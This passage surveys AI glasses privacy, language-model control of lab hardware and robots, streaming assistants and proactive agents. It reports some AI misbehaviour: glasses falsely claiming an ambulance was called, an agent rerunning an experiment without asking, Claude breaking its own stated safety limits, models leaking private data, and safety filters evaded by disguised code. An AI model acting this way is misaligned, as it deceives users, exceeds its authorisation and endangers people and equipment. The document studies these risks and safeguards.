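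Of these limits, only the recording light is meant to alert bystanders directly. In 2021, the Irish and Italian regulators doubted that it worked, saying that nobody had shown them comprehensive field tests of the light on Meta's first Ray-Ban model, according to Silicon Republic's *Here’s why you’re seeing so many ads for Meta's smart glasses*. *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026) gave further reason for doubt. Only one of the six pairs had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday conditions, and five kept recording after testers covered the light. The authority didn't name the brands, so the results can't be attributed to Meta or any other company.

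Meta has made the recording light on its glasses harder to defeat during 2026. One update disables the camera if the glasses detect damage to the light, and another stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through. Engadget's *Meta is closing a loophole* also reports that people can still buy cheap accessories that defeat the light without being detected.

The EDPB wants indicators to work in different lighting and to cover images that a device captures for an AI assistant, which Meta's light does not. AGI's *Occhiali smart che filmano di nascosto, l’Ue chiede luci e suoni* (2026) reports that the EDPB also suggests warnings on bystanders' phones. An Android app called Nearby Glasses already looks for the glasses' Bluetooth signals. According to ID.nl's *AI-camerabril kopen?*, the app can't tell whether the glasses are recording and sometimes mistakes other products from the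 same manufacturer for glasses. Even an accurate warning doesn't stop the recording, so bystanders still have to leave, object or put up with it.

### Processing on the device

If a device analyses a picture itself and sends nothing out, no company's staff can look at the picture and nobody can steal it from a server. But glasses have little room for a processor and battery, and all the AI features in the Dutch tests relied on outside servers. One pair sent data to a server in China, although its privacy statement named Singapore.

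Meta's proposed alternative, Private Processing, uses the cloud but tries to keep Meta itself from reading the data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, describes the steps:

1. The glasses obtain anonymous credentials at random times, which prevents Meta's login service from tying a request to an account.
2. A relay run by another company forwards the request to a gateway, which chooses a protected computing environment.
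3. Before sending any personal data, the glasses check that environment's hardware and software against a public ledger. If the check fails, they refuse to connect.
4. The model runs inside the protected environment. Anything kept for later leaves it only in encrypted form, and the user's device holds the key.

This design would have dealt with much of what the Kenyan workers described if it had covered the features involved. At the September announcement, Meta hadn't said which features would use it or when, according to Playtech's *Meta își schimbă tactica pentru ochelarii AI* (2026). The design makes oversight harder in one respect, because Meta's engineers can't inspect the system's memory to find out why something failed.

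Neither approach protects a bystander from the wearer, who still receives the answer. NameTag is the clearest example. It would have compared faces on the wearer's own phone, but that would not have stopped the wearer from learning the name of a stranger who wanted to keep it private.

### Redaction, retention and triggers

Another approach is to remove sensitive details before the model receives the data, as *GeoCloak* (2026) does for location. One model looks for clues to where a photograph was taken, other software finds the corresponding parts of the image, and an image editor alters them while keeping the scene recognisable. The edits made several models substantially less accurate at identifying the administrative area, and they harmed image quality less than adding noise to the pixels did. The paper lists cost, the plausibility of the edited scene and tests against determined opponents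 as open problems.

Redaction works best when somebody knows which details will matter, which is hard to predict with a general model. Software that blurs faces will leave a name badge or a distinctive coat visible. It may also miss faces, and whistleblowers told the Swedish newspapers that Meta's blurring was inconsistent. Thorough redaction also removes information that the user may need. For example, a blind person may want the glasses to read the same street sign that reveals where a photograph was taken.

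Storing recordings only briefly limits how much a thief, a court or a curious employee can find later. The EDPB recommends this to manufacturers, along with limits on continuous recording, according to Punto Informatico's *Smart glass*. But a model can draw conclusions from an image almost immediately, and deleting the image doesn't delete them. If an assistant has noted that a neighbour appears to be pregnant, the note may remain in the conversation long after the image is gone.

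Devices that collect data only when triggered, such as by a button or a spoken wake word, avoid collecting most unneeded data. This safeguard fails when the device starts by mistake or the wearer forgets that it is on. Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses* (2026) reports that two US senators questioned Meta about accidental activation in October 2026. The wearer also controls the trigger, so it doesn't protect people the wearer films on purpose.

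Newer features conflict with both short retention and triggers. Meta wants Private Processing to support continuous transcription and long-term recall. An assistant can't remind its wearer what a colleague said in March unless it was listening then and kept some record. Models that take in live sound or video must also stay on between questions. Leaving out the sensor is the surest limit. Meta now sells a $349 pair of glasses without a camera, although they still have a microphone.

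### Aid for blind users

Blind and partially sighted people have the most to gain from a camera that can answer unplanned questions. With AI glasses, they can have a menu read aloud, find the right bus or hear a description of an unfamiliar place. In a trial in India with 90 visually impaired people, almost three quarters rated text reading positively, compared with about 45% for descriptions of their surroundings, according to Day.Az's *Норвегия рассматривает запрет на очки с ИИ*. The difference may be because reading text is a narrower task.

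The same article covers an objection to Norway's plan to temporarily ban smart glasses in some public places. Brian Due, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, compared such a ban to banning guide dogs. The comparison is a strong argument against a total ban. Genbeta's *Noruega se plantea prohibir gafas inteligentes con cámara en parques y colegios* reports that Norway's plan would allow exceptions for vulnerable groups, which answers much of the objection. Exempt wearers might still have to explain their disability to strangers who challenge them. The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond, which is suing Meta over its glasses, also wants any sales ban to exempt people with a medical need.

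People who depend on the glasses also suffer most from their errors. When Dutch testers simulated an emergency and asked for resuscitation advice, one pair of glasses repeatedly said that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. A rail assistant that reports a booking it never made has the same fault, but in an emergency the user might delay calling for help. The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets, which a sighted person could reread.

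### Contextual integrity

A blind woman who has her glasses read a letter addressed to her is using the same sensor and model as a man who has his glasses read a letter that a stranger is holding. A rule about cameras would apply equally to both, but they can be distinguished using *contextual integrity*, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. It defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. Whether a flow follows those norms depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. A family doctor may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks the norm.

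The theory also explains why people can still expect some privacy in public. People on a beach accept that others nearby will see them, but not that a stranger may learn their name or keep a searchable record of who was with them.

Models do not follow such norms reliably. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises a 2024 test, PrivacyLens, in which leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions. Models also often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question about it, so a model that can state the right norm may still break it while writing an email. *IDP-Bench* itself tests the case closest to bystander consent, in which a user holds information about other people.

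*MPCI-Bench* (2026) pairs cases in which sharing information is appropriate with cases in which it isn't, across ten kinds of setting. Both are needed because a model that never shared anything would get a perfect score on a test that only counted leaks. The models often shared too much to be helpful, and they leaked a disproportionate amount of what they had inferred from images. That is a concern for smart glasses, which supply mostly images. *Capable but Careless* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate several applications through the screen. To succeed, an agent must pass on some of what it sees and withhold the rest, as the conference assistant with access to a passport number should have done.

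All these tests need an agreed answer about what is appropriate, and *MPCI-Bench* acknowledges that it doesn't fully capture differences between cultures. For smart glasses, the norms are unsettled even within one country. *Smart Glasses*, a leaflet from the Polish regulator UODO, cites a French survey from January 2026 in which 67% of respondents considered the devices a threat to privacy. Yet about 7 million pairs of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses were sold worldwide in 2025. Norway's digitalisation minister has defended the temporary ban as a way to gain time to discuss these norms.

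## Laboratory instruments and robots

Many devices in laboratories and factories change things around them, whereas smart glasses mostly collect information. Heaters warm samples, pumps move liquid and robotic arms carry plates between machines. When a language model controls such devices, its mistakes can spoil materials, break equipment or injure someone.

Laboratories automated this kind of work long before language models, usually with programs written for one set of instruments. Each device tends to have its own commands, and Anthropic says specialists typically need weeks or months to connect several of them.

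### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic began developing MHS with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. At its centre is a *driver*, the software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver also describes the device in a form that a model can use. Suppose a laboratory has a small heated block that keeps a tube of living cells at 37 °C. An agent would come to operate it in five steps:

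1. The laboratory installs a driver that offers simple commands. "Read" returns the block's temperature, and "write" sets a new one.
2. The driver announces the block on the network in a standard format, so that agents and other devices can find it.
3. The staff add tags in ordinary language with facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the temperature at which the cells die. They can write the tags themselves or answer an agent's questions.
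4. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file, which lists what the block can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.
5. The agent reads the file and operates the block through MCP, typed commands or a file of code.

The reference file combines advice with enforced limits. A model may overlook a note that the cells die at 42 °C, but the driver will still block any setting above 39 °C. Both the note and the limit depend on what the staff entered. If somebody types 52 instead of 42, the file will be wrong and the driver may enforce the wrong limit.

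Anthropic plans to publish the standard as open source after the preview. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) points out that the announcement covers physical safeguards but gives no details of how MHS checks an agent's identity, assigns permissions or keeps records.

### The HACP draft

*HACP* (Sun, 2026) proposes another layer between agents and hardware, for small computers with sensors and switches attached. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is an independent submission with no standing as a standard, and it was set to expire on 2 November 2026.

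Under HACP, an agent submits a task, which consists of a stated intent and an ordered list of steps. A program called the server checks the tool and arguments for every step before it starts, and rejects the whole task if any step fails the check. It records each step in a log. The agent can use only the tools that the server had when it started, and each tool has a risk level:

| Level | Meaning |
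|---|---|
| 0 | Reading only |
| 1 | A local change that is easy to reverse |
| 2 | Physical movement or an effect on other programs |
| 3 | Irreversible, destructive or critical to safety |

HACP covers permissions and records more explicitly than Anthropic's announcement does, but it describes the devices in less detail. Each tool has a fixed risk level regardless of the value the agent requests, so a tool that sets a temperature has the same level at 37 °C as at 90 °C. An operator could add a maximum to the tool's schema, but the draft leaves hardware descriptions to other documents. The default ceiling is level 2, so an agent may move physical equipment unless the operator lowers the ceiling.

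### Scripts that run without the model

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, checked a camera image to see how the beam had moved, and adjusted it again. After repeating this several times, it wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command and no further reasoning. MHS supports such scripts because some devices must act faster than a model can reason, and some jobs run for a long time.

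While Claude was experimenting, every adjustment was a separate tool call that the harness could check and a person could interrupt. The script makes all the adjustments within one call. A person can read and test the script beforehand, which isn't possible with decisions a model hasn't made yet. But once the script starts, neither a person nor the model considers each adjustment, so if a colleague has since put a mirror in the beam's path, the script will continue unless it includes a check for that.

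Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Duke University let Claude Opus 4.8 write control scripts for an ion trap, an apparatus that holds charged atoms in place with electric fields. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* describes the filter that automatically inspects these scripts. The filter first checks for forbidden kinds of code. It then runs the script on simulated hardware and compares every voltage, frequency and pulse with the laboratory's limits for each device. If the script passes, the filter authorises that exact call. It blocks values outside the limits and refers unlisted devices to a person.

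The filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a test set and blocked every direct request that exceeded a limit, but disguised code could still get past some of its checks. It contains no language model, so the same script and limits always produce the same decision.

Scripts that react to measurements are much harder to check. The simulated light detector at Duke always reports darkness, so if a script does one thing after a dark reading and another after a bright one, the filter checks only the first. A script with 20 such yes-or-no measurements can have 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, paths. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to scripts whose hardware commands don't depend on measurements made during the run. Approvals can also go out of date, because the filter stores them and somebody must cancel the old ones by hand if the laboratory later tightens a limit.

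### Early results

The most detailed MHS results come from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers controlled by lasers. Each laser must stay locked to an exact frequency, and when a disturbance breaks the lock, an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore it. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude developed a recovery program by experimenting on a test laser, while engineers set the scope and reviewed every step. The finished program reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and chooses a recovery.

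QuEra tested the program on seven kinds of fault, with 100 trials of each, without specifying the fault in advance. The program restored the lock in 695 of the 700 trials, or 99.3%. Recovering from the hardest faults took roughly 10 to 14 seconds. QuEra traces all five failures to one problem with the test equipment, and the program didn't report any of them as a success. During the pilot, the laser also lost its frequency on its own 43 times and recovered automatically each time. That is encouraging, but 43 successes out of 43 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

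The 99.3% figure describes the finished program, which runs without a model, so it doesn't measure how reliably Claude would control the laser live. The improvement over QuEra's earlier, hand-written script is also uncertain. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that the old script worked 58% of the time and took 150 seconds. QuEra's post gives neither figure and says the script took two to three weeks to write, while Digital Trends says months. Neither account establishes that the old script was tested in the same 700 trials.

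QuEra's program is also the kind that the Duke filter could not fully check, because the program's actions depend on what it measures. The evidence for its safety comes from the trials and from limits that MHS enforces at the hardware level.

At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran experiments that measure the effect of a substance at a series of concentrations. It coordinated a pipetting machine, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras, which were spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Anthropic reports that the experiments ran about three times faster than with the old set-up, but that figure doesn't separate the model's contribution from the benefit of connecting the machines. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the technology company noze, adds that the first run used concentrations too high to give a usable curve. Without asking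 anyone, the agent discarded that plate and repeated the experiment with a lower maximum concentration.

Agents can also operate instruments without MHS. OpenAI describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol ran measurements on an uncalibrated six-qubit quantum chip, using a researcher's written instructions for each type of experiment.

The biotechnology company Genentech had more trouble when it used Claude to automate a protein measurement. Some samples foamed and caused errors, which Claude mistook for software faults. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude's first response produced more foam. According to noze, Claude kept retrying in the same well, the small hollow that holds the sample, and stirred the liquid again each time. After the researchers explained the problem, Claude moved to a clean well, mixed less and continued this way for the rest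 of the run.

### Wrong beliefs about the physical world

Genentech had authorised Claude to pipette those samples, so no permission check would have stopped the retries. The commands were correctly formed, but Claude based them on a false belief about what was in the well. When a software agent makes a similar mistake, a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a laboratory can't restore a sample that it has overheated or contaminated.

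Trial and error is suitable when a bad setting can be undone. When QuEra asked Claude to improve a laser's stability, the agent evaluated roughly 12,500 settings, and the system detected and reversed every one that broke the laser's lock. A similar search for the best temperature for a patient's only tube of cells could destroy them with the first bad setting.

An agent also learns about the physical world through sensors, which can give false readings. Thermometers drift as they age, and a probe can slip out of place and still return plausible numbers. QuEra's laser can settle at the wrong frequency and still appear locked, so the recovery program needs two signals before it reports success, one that shows a lock and another that measures the wavelength against an absolute reference.

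Models don't always notice when their readings make no sense. In *I gave Claude a laser*, an experimental physicist connected Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, to a cheap laser diode. In one run, Claude set the voltage too low for the diode to work properly. It then kept raising the current setting and getting the same reading until it ran out of steps, without investigating the cause. Wang and colleagues saw a related problem with the newer Opus 4.8 when it tried to cancel magnetic interference from the power supply. The agent had the relevant physics knowledge, but people repeatedly had to tell it that an approach had stopped working. In such cases, having a person question the agent's assumptions may help more than giving the agent more permissions.

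### Range limits, interlocks and emergency stops

The physicist also tested whether written warnings could keep the model within a safe range. The task was to estimate the current at which the diode starts to produce a laser beam, without reaching it. Warnings about eye injuries made no apparent difference. When the physicist asked for a plan first, Claude wrote sensible safety rules and then broke them. The physicist counted only one of 13 runs as a real success, and its prompt gave the usual range of currents, the right voltage and a brightness at which to stop. In another run, Claude had a numerical stopping point but crossed it three times. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory that relies on instructions alone still depends on the model to check itself.

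A *range limit* in the driver works without relying on the model's memory, provided that it suits the whole set-up. The physicist's power supply accepted settings from 0 to 5 amperes, a range that suited the supply itself but not the diode attached to it. The diode needed only about a hundredth of an ampere to start lasing, and in one run Claude raised the setting to 5 amperes. Limits on single devices can also miss combined effects, such as several permitted beams that together are too powerful, so the Duke laboratory must set its own limit on the total power. It gives the agent no access to its most hazardous equipment, such as the oven that supplies atoms to the trap.

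These limits may become legally important in Europe. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that the EU's new Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027, and argues that an MHS file limiting a robot arm's speed could count as such a function.

An *interlock* prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, a laser cutter may fire only when its lid is closed. The Carnegie Mellon team tested interlocks by creating six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. In all six cases, MHS blocked the action before anything moved. This is useful evidence, but the team chose the faults, and a lab can have problems nobody thought to check for, as Genentech did with foam.

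An *emergency stop* halts a machine that is already moving. The robot manufacturer RobCo distinguishes two types in its *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and cuts the power after 300 milliseconds. Standard Bots' *Safety* describes a robot arm whose emergency button starts a category 1 stop, applies the brakes and stays pressed until somebody twists it to release it.

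Cancelling a task in software is a much weaker safeguard. Under HACP, the server waits for the current step to yield and must not force it to end partway through a hardware operation. This avoids leaving a device in an unknown state, but it does not protect someone standing in front of a moving arm. A stop button's effectiveness also depends on how quickly a person presses it. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) reports a pilot experiment with nine people in which the distance the arm travelled before it stopped increased linearly with its speed.

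### The simplex architecture and a heater

Switching a machine off isn't always safe. Cells in an incubator may die if the heat goes off overnight, and a drone can't safely stop its motors in the air. The *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, deals with this by using two controllers. A complex controller does the work most of the time, and a simple one takes over when the system gets close to a safety boundary. Engineers must verify the simple controller and the rule for switching between the two, but not the complex controller. This makes the design attractive for language models, which nobody knows how to verify in that sense.

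The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the cells in the heated block die at 42 °C, and an agent's script sets the heater's power directly to warm them quickly to 37 °C. The simple controller is a thermostat that turns the heater off above 37 °C and on again, at low power, below 36.5 °C. It must take over early enough to allow for three things:

- At full power, the block warms by up to 0.1 °C per second. The software checks it every 5 seconds, so it can gain 0.5 °C between checks.
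- After the heater turns off, heat left in it can warm the block by another 1.0 °C.
- The thermometer may read up to 0.5 °C too low.

The thermostat must therefore take over when the reading reaches 42 − 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 40.0 °C. If the reading is 39.9 °C, the true temperature could be 40.4 °C, rise to 40.9 °C by the next check and peak at 41.9 °C, just below the danger point. With checks every 35 seconds, the allowance for heating between checks grows to 3.5 °C and the switching point falls to 37.0 °C, which is the temperature the cells need. The agent's script would then have almost no room to work, so this job suits a small, fast program better than a language model.

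The calculation fails if the thermometer is less accurate than assumed. Suppose its probe has slipped and it now reads 6 °C too low. The agent gets a reading of 37 °C, as planned, while the cells are at 43 °C and dying. A range limit of 39 °C doesn't stop the agent, and the thermostat doesn't take over at 40 °C, because the limit and the thermostat both rely on the same wrong reading. A second thermometer would expose the fault. If two thermometers are each accurate to within 0.5 °C, their readings can't differ by more than 1 °C, so an interlock could turn off the heater and call somebody whenever the difference is larger.

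### Robots driven by language models

Robots also move through spaces that people may share. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.7 could operate a dog-sized, four-legged robot. In each of three trials, a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered a prompt and approved the model's commands. Claude had to connect to the robot's camera and distance sensor, write programs to control the robot and track its path, and detect a beach ball.

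On the four tasks that allow a full comparison, Claude took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. In August 2025, a team of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise needed 181 minutes for the same tasks with help from an older Claude model, and a second team needed 361 minutes without it. The older model couldn't do the tasks by itself.

Claude was much less successful at fetching the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the movement well enough to bring the ball back. People using a hand-held controller managed this after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did it, so the robot was capable of the task. None of the tests required Claude to develop low-level control of the robot's movements.

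The physicist's laser diode was easier to control. Claude came within 1.3% of a target brightness in all three attempts by repeatedly narrowing the range of currents. The diode stayed as it was while Claude chose the next setting, whereas a ball keeps rolling, so a correction based on its position a few seconds earlier may push it further off course.

Claude can set up a robot quickly, which also matters for safety. During the 2025 experiment, a runaway robot almost hit one of the teams, whose members had spent hours learning about the machine. Someone who lets a model do the same work in ten minutes may have a moving robot before learning how fast it can go or limiting its speed.

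## Live streams and the cost of delay

Many things keep changing while a model works out its next step. A ball rolls, seats are sold, and people walk towards open manholes. *Streaming models* are meant for such situations. They take in audio or video as it arrives and must decide when to respond as well as how. *DIVE* (2026) lists commercial examples including OpenAI's GPT-Realtime series and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

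### How a streaming model works

Cui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniCPM-o 4.5*, describe an open model that can run on a device with 12 GB of memory. It works in chunks of one second:

1. Encoders convert the latest video frames and the last second of sound into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The software adds them to the sequence of everything received and said so far.
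2. The model chooses between listening and speaking.
3. If it speaks, it produces about a second's worth of words. Then the next chunk arrives and the cycle repeats.

The model can therefore change what it is saying when the scene changes. Shorter chunks would give it fresher input but less information in each one. When Cui, Xu and colleagues cut the chunks to a tenth of a second, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.65 to 0.32. Speech also takes longer to play than text takes to write, so a model that writes too far ahead describes a scene that has passed. MiniCPM-o writes less in a chunk when its speech has fallen behind the text.

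*ROMA* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses a separate component to decide when to speak. The model receives one second of sound with two video frames, and the component then estimates the probability that a response is due. The model speaks only if the estimate passes a threshold. Without this component, the model's score on one test of timely alerts fell from 37.5% to 12.5%. The model also stores its calculations for the earlier part of the stream, so it processes only the newest second, which takes about 0.37 seconds.

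A model that stores the past may not use it well. In *OmniPro* (2026), a test with 2,700 samples, models kept on average only 37% of their early performance when the event they were waiting for came late in the video. Long reasoning can also interrupt the conversation, so *DuplexOmni* (2026) pairs a fast layer that keeps talking and listening with a slower one that reasons alongside it.

Answering questions about a finished recording is easier for a model than answering during a live stream. The model can use the end of the video to interpret the beginning, and it doesn't have to decide when to answer because the person asking has already done so. *OmniInteract* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested MiniCPM-o 4.5 on the same mathematics problems in both forms. Its answers scored 0.68 out of 1 with the finished recording and 0.35 live. The comparison covers only one model and one kind of problem,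 but it suggests that results on recordings may overstate how well an assistant performs live.

### Realtime-Bench

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much delay hurts a model's performance when it has to act. Of its 50 tasks, 30 imitate websites and 20 are games. In one web task, the model must win a live auction without bidding over $3,600. In one game, it must steer a moving snake to five apples. The 12 models tested included ordinary models, streaming models and "decision models", which return a structured choice instead of free text. The models generally received one screenshot per second and a list of the elements they could click.

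Tang and colleagues ran the tasks with three clocks. The *wall clock* keeps the task running while the model computes, as it would in real use. The *paused clock* freezes the task until the model chooses an action. The *token clock* advances the task by a fixed amount for every token the model generates, regardless of the real computing time.

With real delays, the best result in any run was 44%, from GPT-6 Astra. The same model solved 36% of the tasks in all three tries, which is the more useful figure for something like a ticket sale, where there is only one chance. Tang and colleagues compared all three clocks on six models, including these two:

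| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could do most of the tasks when the clock was paused. More reasoning improved their results in that setting but worsened them when reasoning took time. Kimi K3 was an exception, as its score under the token clock rose from 24% to 36% when it reasoned more.

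The token clock uses a simple formula for the delay before an action takes effect:

Δ*t* = *n* / (*Bf*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model generates between receiving a screenshot and choosing an action, *f* is the number of screenshots per simulated second, and *B* is the number of tokens that fit between two screenshots. Tang and colleagues set *f* to 1 and *B* to 64, so 64 tokens take one simulated second. If a model generates 640 tokens of thought, its action comes 640 / 64 = 10 seconds late, and it misses the screenshots in between. If a ticket stays on sale for 8 seconds, the model must decide within 8 × 64 = 512 tokens.

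Models don't reliably keep to such a budget even when given the deadline. In the board game Gomoku, with ten seconds allowed per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit and then kept rechecking coordinates for 1,501 tokens. This took 12.52 real seconds, so it ran out of time on its first move. The token clock would have counted 23.5 seconds, so the formula is a poor guide to how fast a particular service runs. It also leaves out the time needed to send and process the screenshot. However, it counts the same time per token for every model, which separates a model's behavior from the speed of its supplier's hardware. By this measure, all four ordinary models in the comparison beat both streaming models.

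Speed alone wasn't enough either. Jev 1.13, a decision model that attempted only the web tasks, took less than half a second per decision but solved only four of those tasks in all three tries.

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people, who together made five attempts at each task. People succeeded in 72.0% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded in 7.3% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 52.2%. People's advantage in the games is consistent with their speed, as they acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents acted every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules of the web tasks. But participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, so 7.3% is surprisingly low. Someone who uses a booking system every day would presumably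 do much better.

Of 2,326 failures with an identifiable cause, 41% involved timing: the model reasoned for too long (19%), acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted (13%), or missed a change (9%). GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models tested, assigned these causes.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

A live assistant can also fail by speaking when nobody needs help. *Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 videos of everyday situations, most of them synthetic. The assistant had to step in at least once in 290 videos and stay silent throughout the other 110. The best of 12 model configurations handled 13 of the 290 videos (4.48%) completely correctly. Four human participants averaged 53.10%, so the standard was strict but achievable.

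Some models responded far too often and others hardly at all. JoyAI gave the right help in time for 20% of the 555 events that needed it, the highest share of any model, but it also responded during all 110 quiet videos. Gander stayed silent in 99.09% of those videos but caught only 1.08% of the events. JoyAI would therefore rank above Gander in a test that counted only missed events, but below it in one that counted only interruptions.

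Reminding a model of its task made it catch more events but also interrupt more. When Hong and colleagues repeated the instruction to Gemini 3.8 Live every five seconds, the share of events it handled correctly rose from 3.42% to 20.54%. Its unwanted remarks also rose, from 0.57 to 5.16 for each minute it should have been quiet. At that rate, a blind person using the assistant on an hour-long walk where nothing needed reporting would hear about 310 unwanted remarks, and might well switch it off before it said anything useful.

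Missing and wrong answers were a larger problem here than late ones. When Hong and colleagues rescored the recorded answers with ten extra seconds allowed for each, no model gained more than 5.95 percentage points. In a video of a fall in a bathroom, MiniCPM-o 4.5 responded in time but advised lifting the man at once. It should have advised against moving hastily and told the user to call for emergency help.

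Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, found a similar split with P3IBench, a set of 533 samples that includes warnings of traffic accidents and guidance through practical tasks. The benchmark multiplies the score for a correct response by *e*<sup>−0.05*d*</sup>, where *d* is the number of seconds between the response and the right moment, so a response that is ten seconds off keeps about 61% of its score. It also divides the score when a model responds repeatedly to the same event. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 46.59 out of 100.

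Models built for finished videos tended to repeat themselves on P3IBench. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three or more responses in 53 of 100 accident cases and scored 21.27 on them, but would have scored 71.39 without the penalty for repetition. Models trained for live use tended to respond too rarely, and MMDuet2 missed every accident.

Extra training raised another small model's accident score from 41.78 to 87.59. Under a version of the score that gives no credit for speaking before the marked moment, the model improved only from 30.93 to 32.88. An early collision warning can be useful, but a model that learns to warn early may also warn before there is any evidence of danger. The model's score for guidance through practical tasks stayed at about 9.

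OmniInteract adds cases in which a person interrupts or changes the subject. Its 250 videos contain 1,430 moments that require a response, and the best of four models scored 0.368 out of 1. When a single instruction required several responses over time, as in guiding someone through a recipe, the best score was 0.052. In 120 cases, a person asked the assistant to watch for something and then asked an unrelated question while it waited. Gemini 2.5 Flash Live answered many of the new questions but failed to return to the original request in 119 of the cases, while MiniCPM-o 4.5 failed to return in 55.

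That failure is hard for the user to notice. Someone who asks an assistant to say when the pan boils will take its silence to mean the pan isn't boiling, but the assistant may have stopped watching. For anything important, a separate timer or alarm is safer.

### Assistants that act unasked

When a traveller asks an assistant for a train that arrives before six, anyone can check the booking against the request. But if the assistant detects a station announcement about a delay and moves the booking to an earlier train without being asked, there is no request to check the change against, even if the record shows exactly what the assistant did. Whether the change was right depends on preferences the traveller may never have stated.

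In the streaming model MiniCPM-o 4.5, user requests are "no longer treated as a privileged conversational role" and arrive mainly through the same audio as everything else in the room. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that an unprompted agent may both decide whether to step in and explain why its proposal suits the user. That explanation may be helpful, but it can't serve as an independent check because it comes from the system that needs checking.

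*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines an action as unprompted when it adds something the user's instruction didn't entail, such as a new goal, a time to act or a commitment to a third party. For example, "Tell me if my train is late" covers sending a message but not making a new booking. The paper lets the agent stay silent, ask, assist or act, and it keeps the user's authorisation in a separate record that others can verify.

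When an agent acts without a request, its action can only be checked against what it was allowed to do. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a colleague asking the user for something in a conversation the agent can follow. The colleague isn't addressing the agent and has no authority over it, but the agent has a standing commitment to look after the user's obligations. It may make a note, schedule the work or draft a reply if its policy permits. Checking an action against permissions is weaker than checking it against a request. A rule that lets an assistant spend up to £20 on changes will stop a £50 mistake, but it allows a pointless £15 change as well as a useful one.

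Another approach is to require the agent to get the user's approval before it acts. In the test environment of *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), an agent must list the exact actions it proposes. A fixed program, not a language model, decides whether the simulated user approves, and it doesn't permit actions it doesn't recognise. While the simulated user is asleep, the agent gets no decision. The approved list serves as a request that the agent's actions can be checked against, but by the time a real user wakes up and agrees, the situation may have changed.

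### Plans and approvals that go out of date

An observation is *stale* when the thing it describes has changed since. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy a ticket for no more than £60:

- At 0 seconds, the agent takes a screenshot that shows the 15:05 at £58. The model starts to work out its next step.
- At 4 seconds, the page updates the fare to £74. The "Buy" button stays where it was.
- At 6.5 seconds, the agent clicks "Buy" and the traveller pays £14 over the limit.

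The model read the price correctly and clicked the right button for the page it had seen, but the page had changed by the time it clicked. The 6.5-second delay is realistic. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a test of computer use. When something changes between being checked and being acted on, security researchers call it a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents and found the problem widespread. Agents that call tools instead of clicking have it too. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes tasks in which an agent reads a calendar or an inbox with one call, then makes a later call as if nothing had changed.

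The risk grows as the wait gets longer. If a fare changes at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, the chance of at least one change in *g* seconds is 1 − *e*<sup>−*g*/600</sup>. This chance is about 1.1% for a gap of 6.5 seconds, and rises to 40% if the agent also waits five minutes for the traveller's approval. Asking for approval can therefore make this error more likely, unless something checks the price again afterwards.

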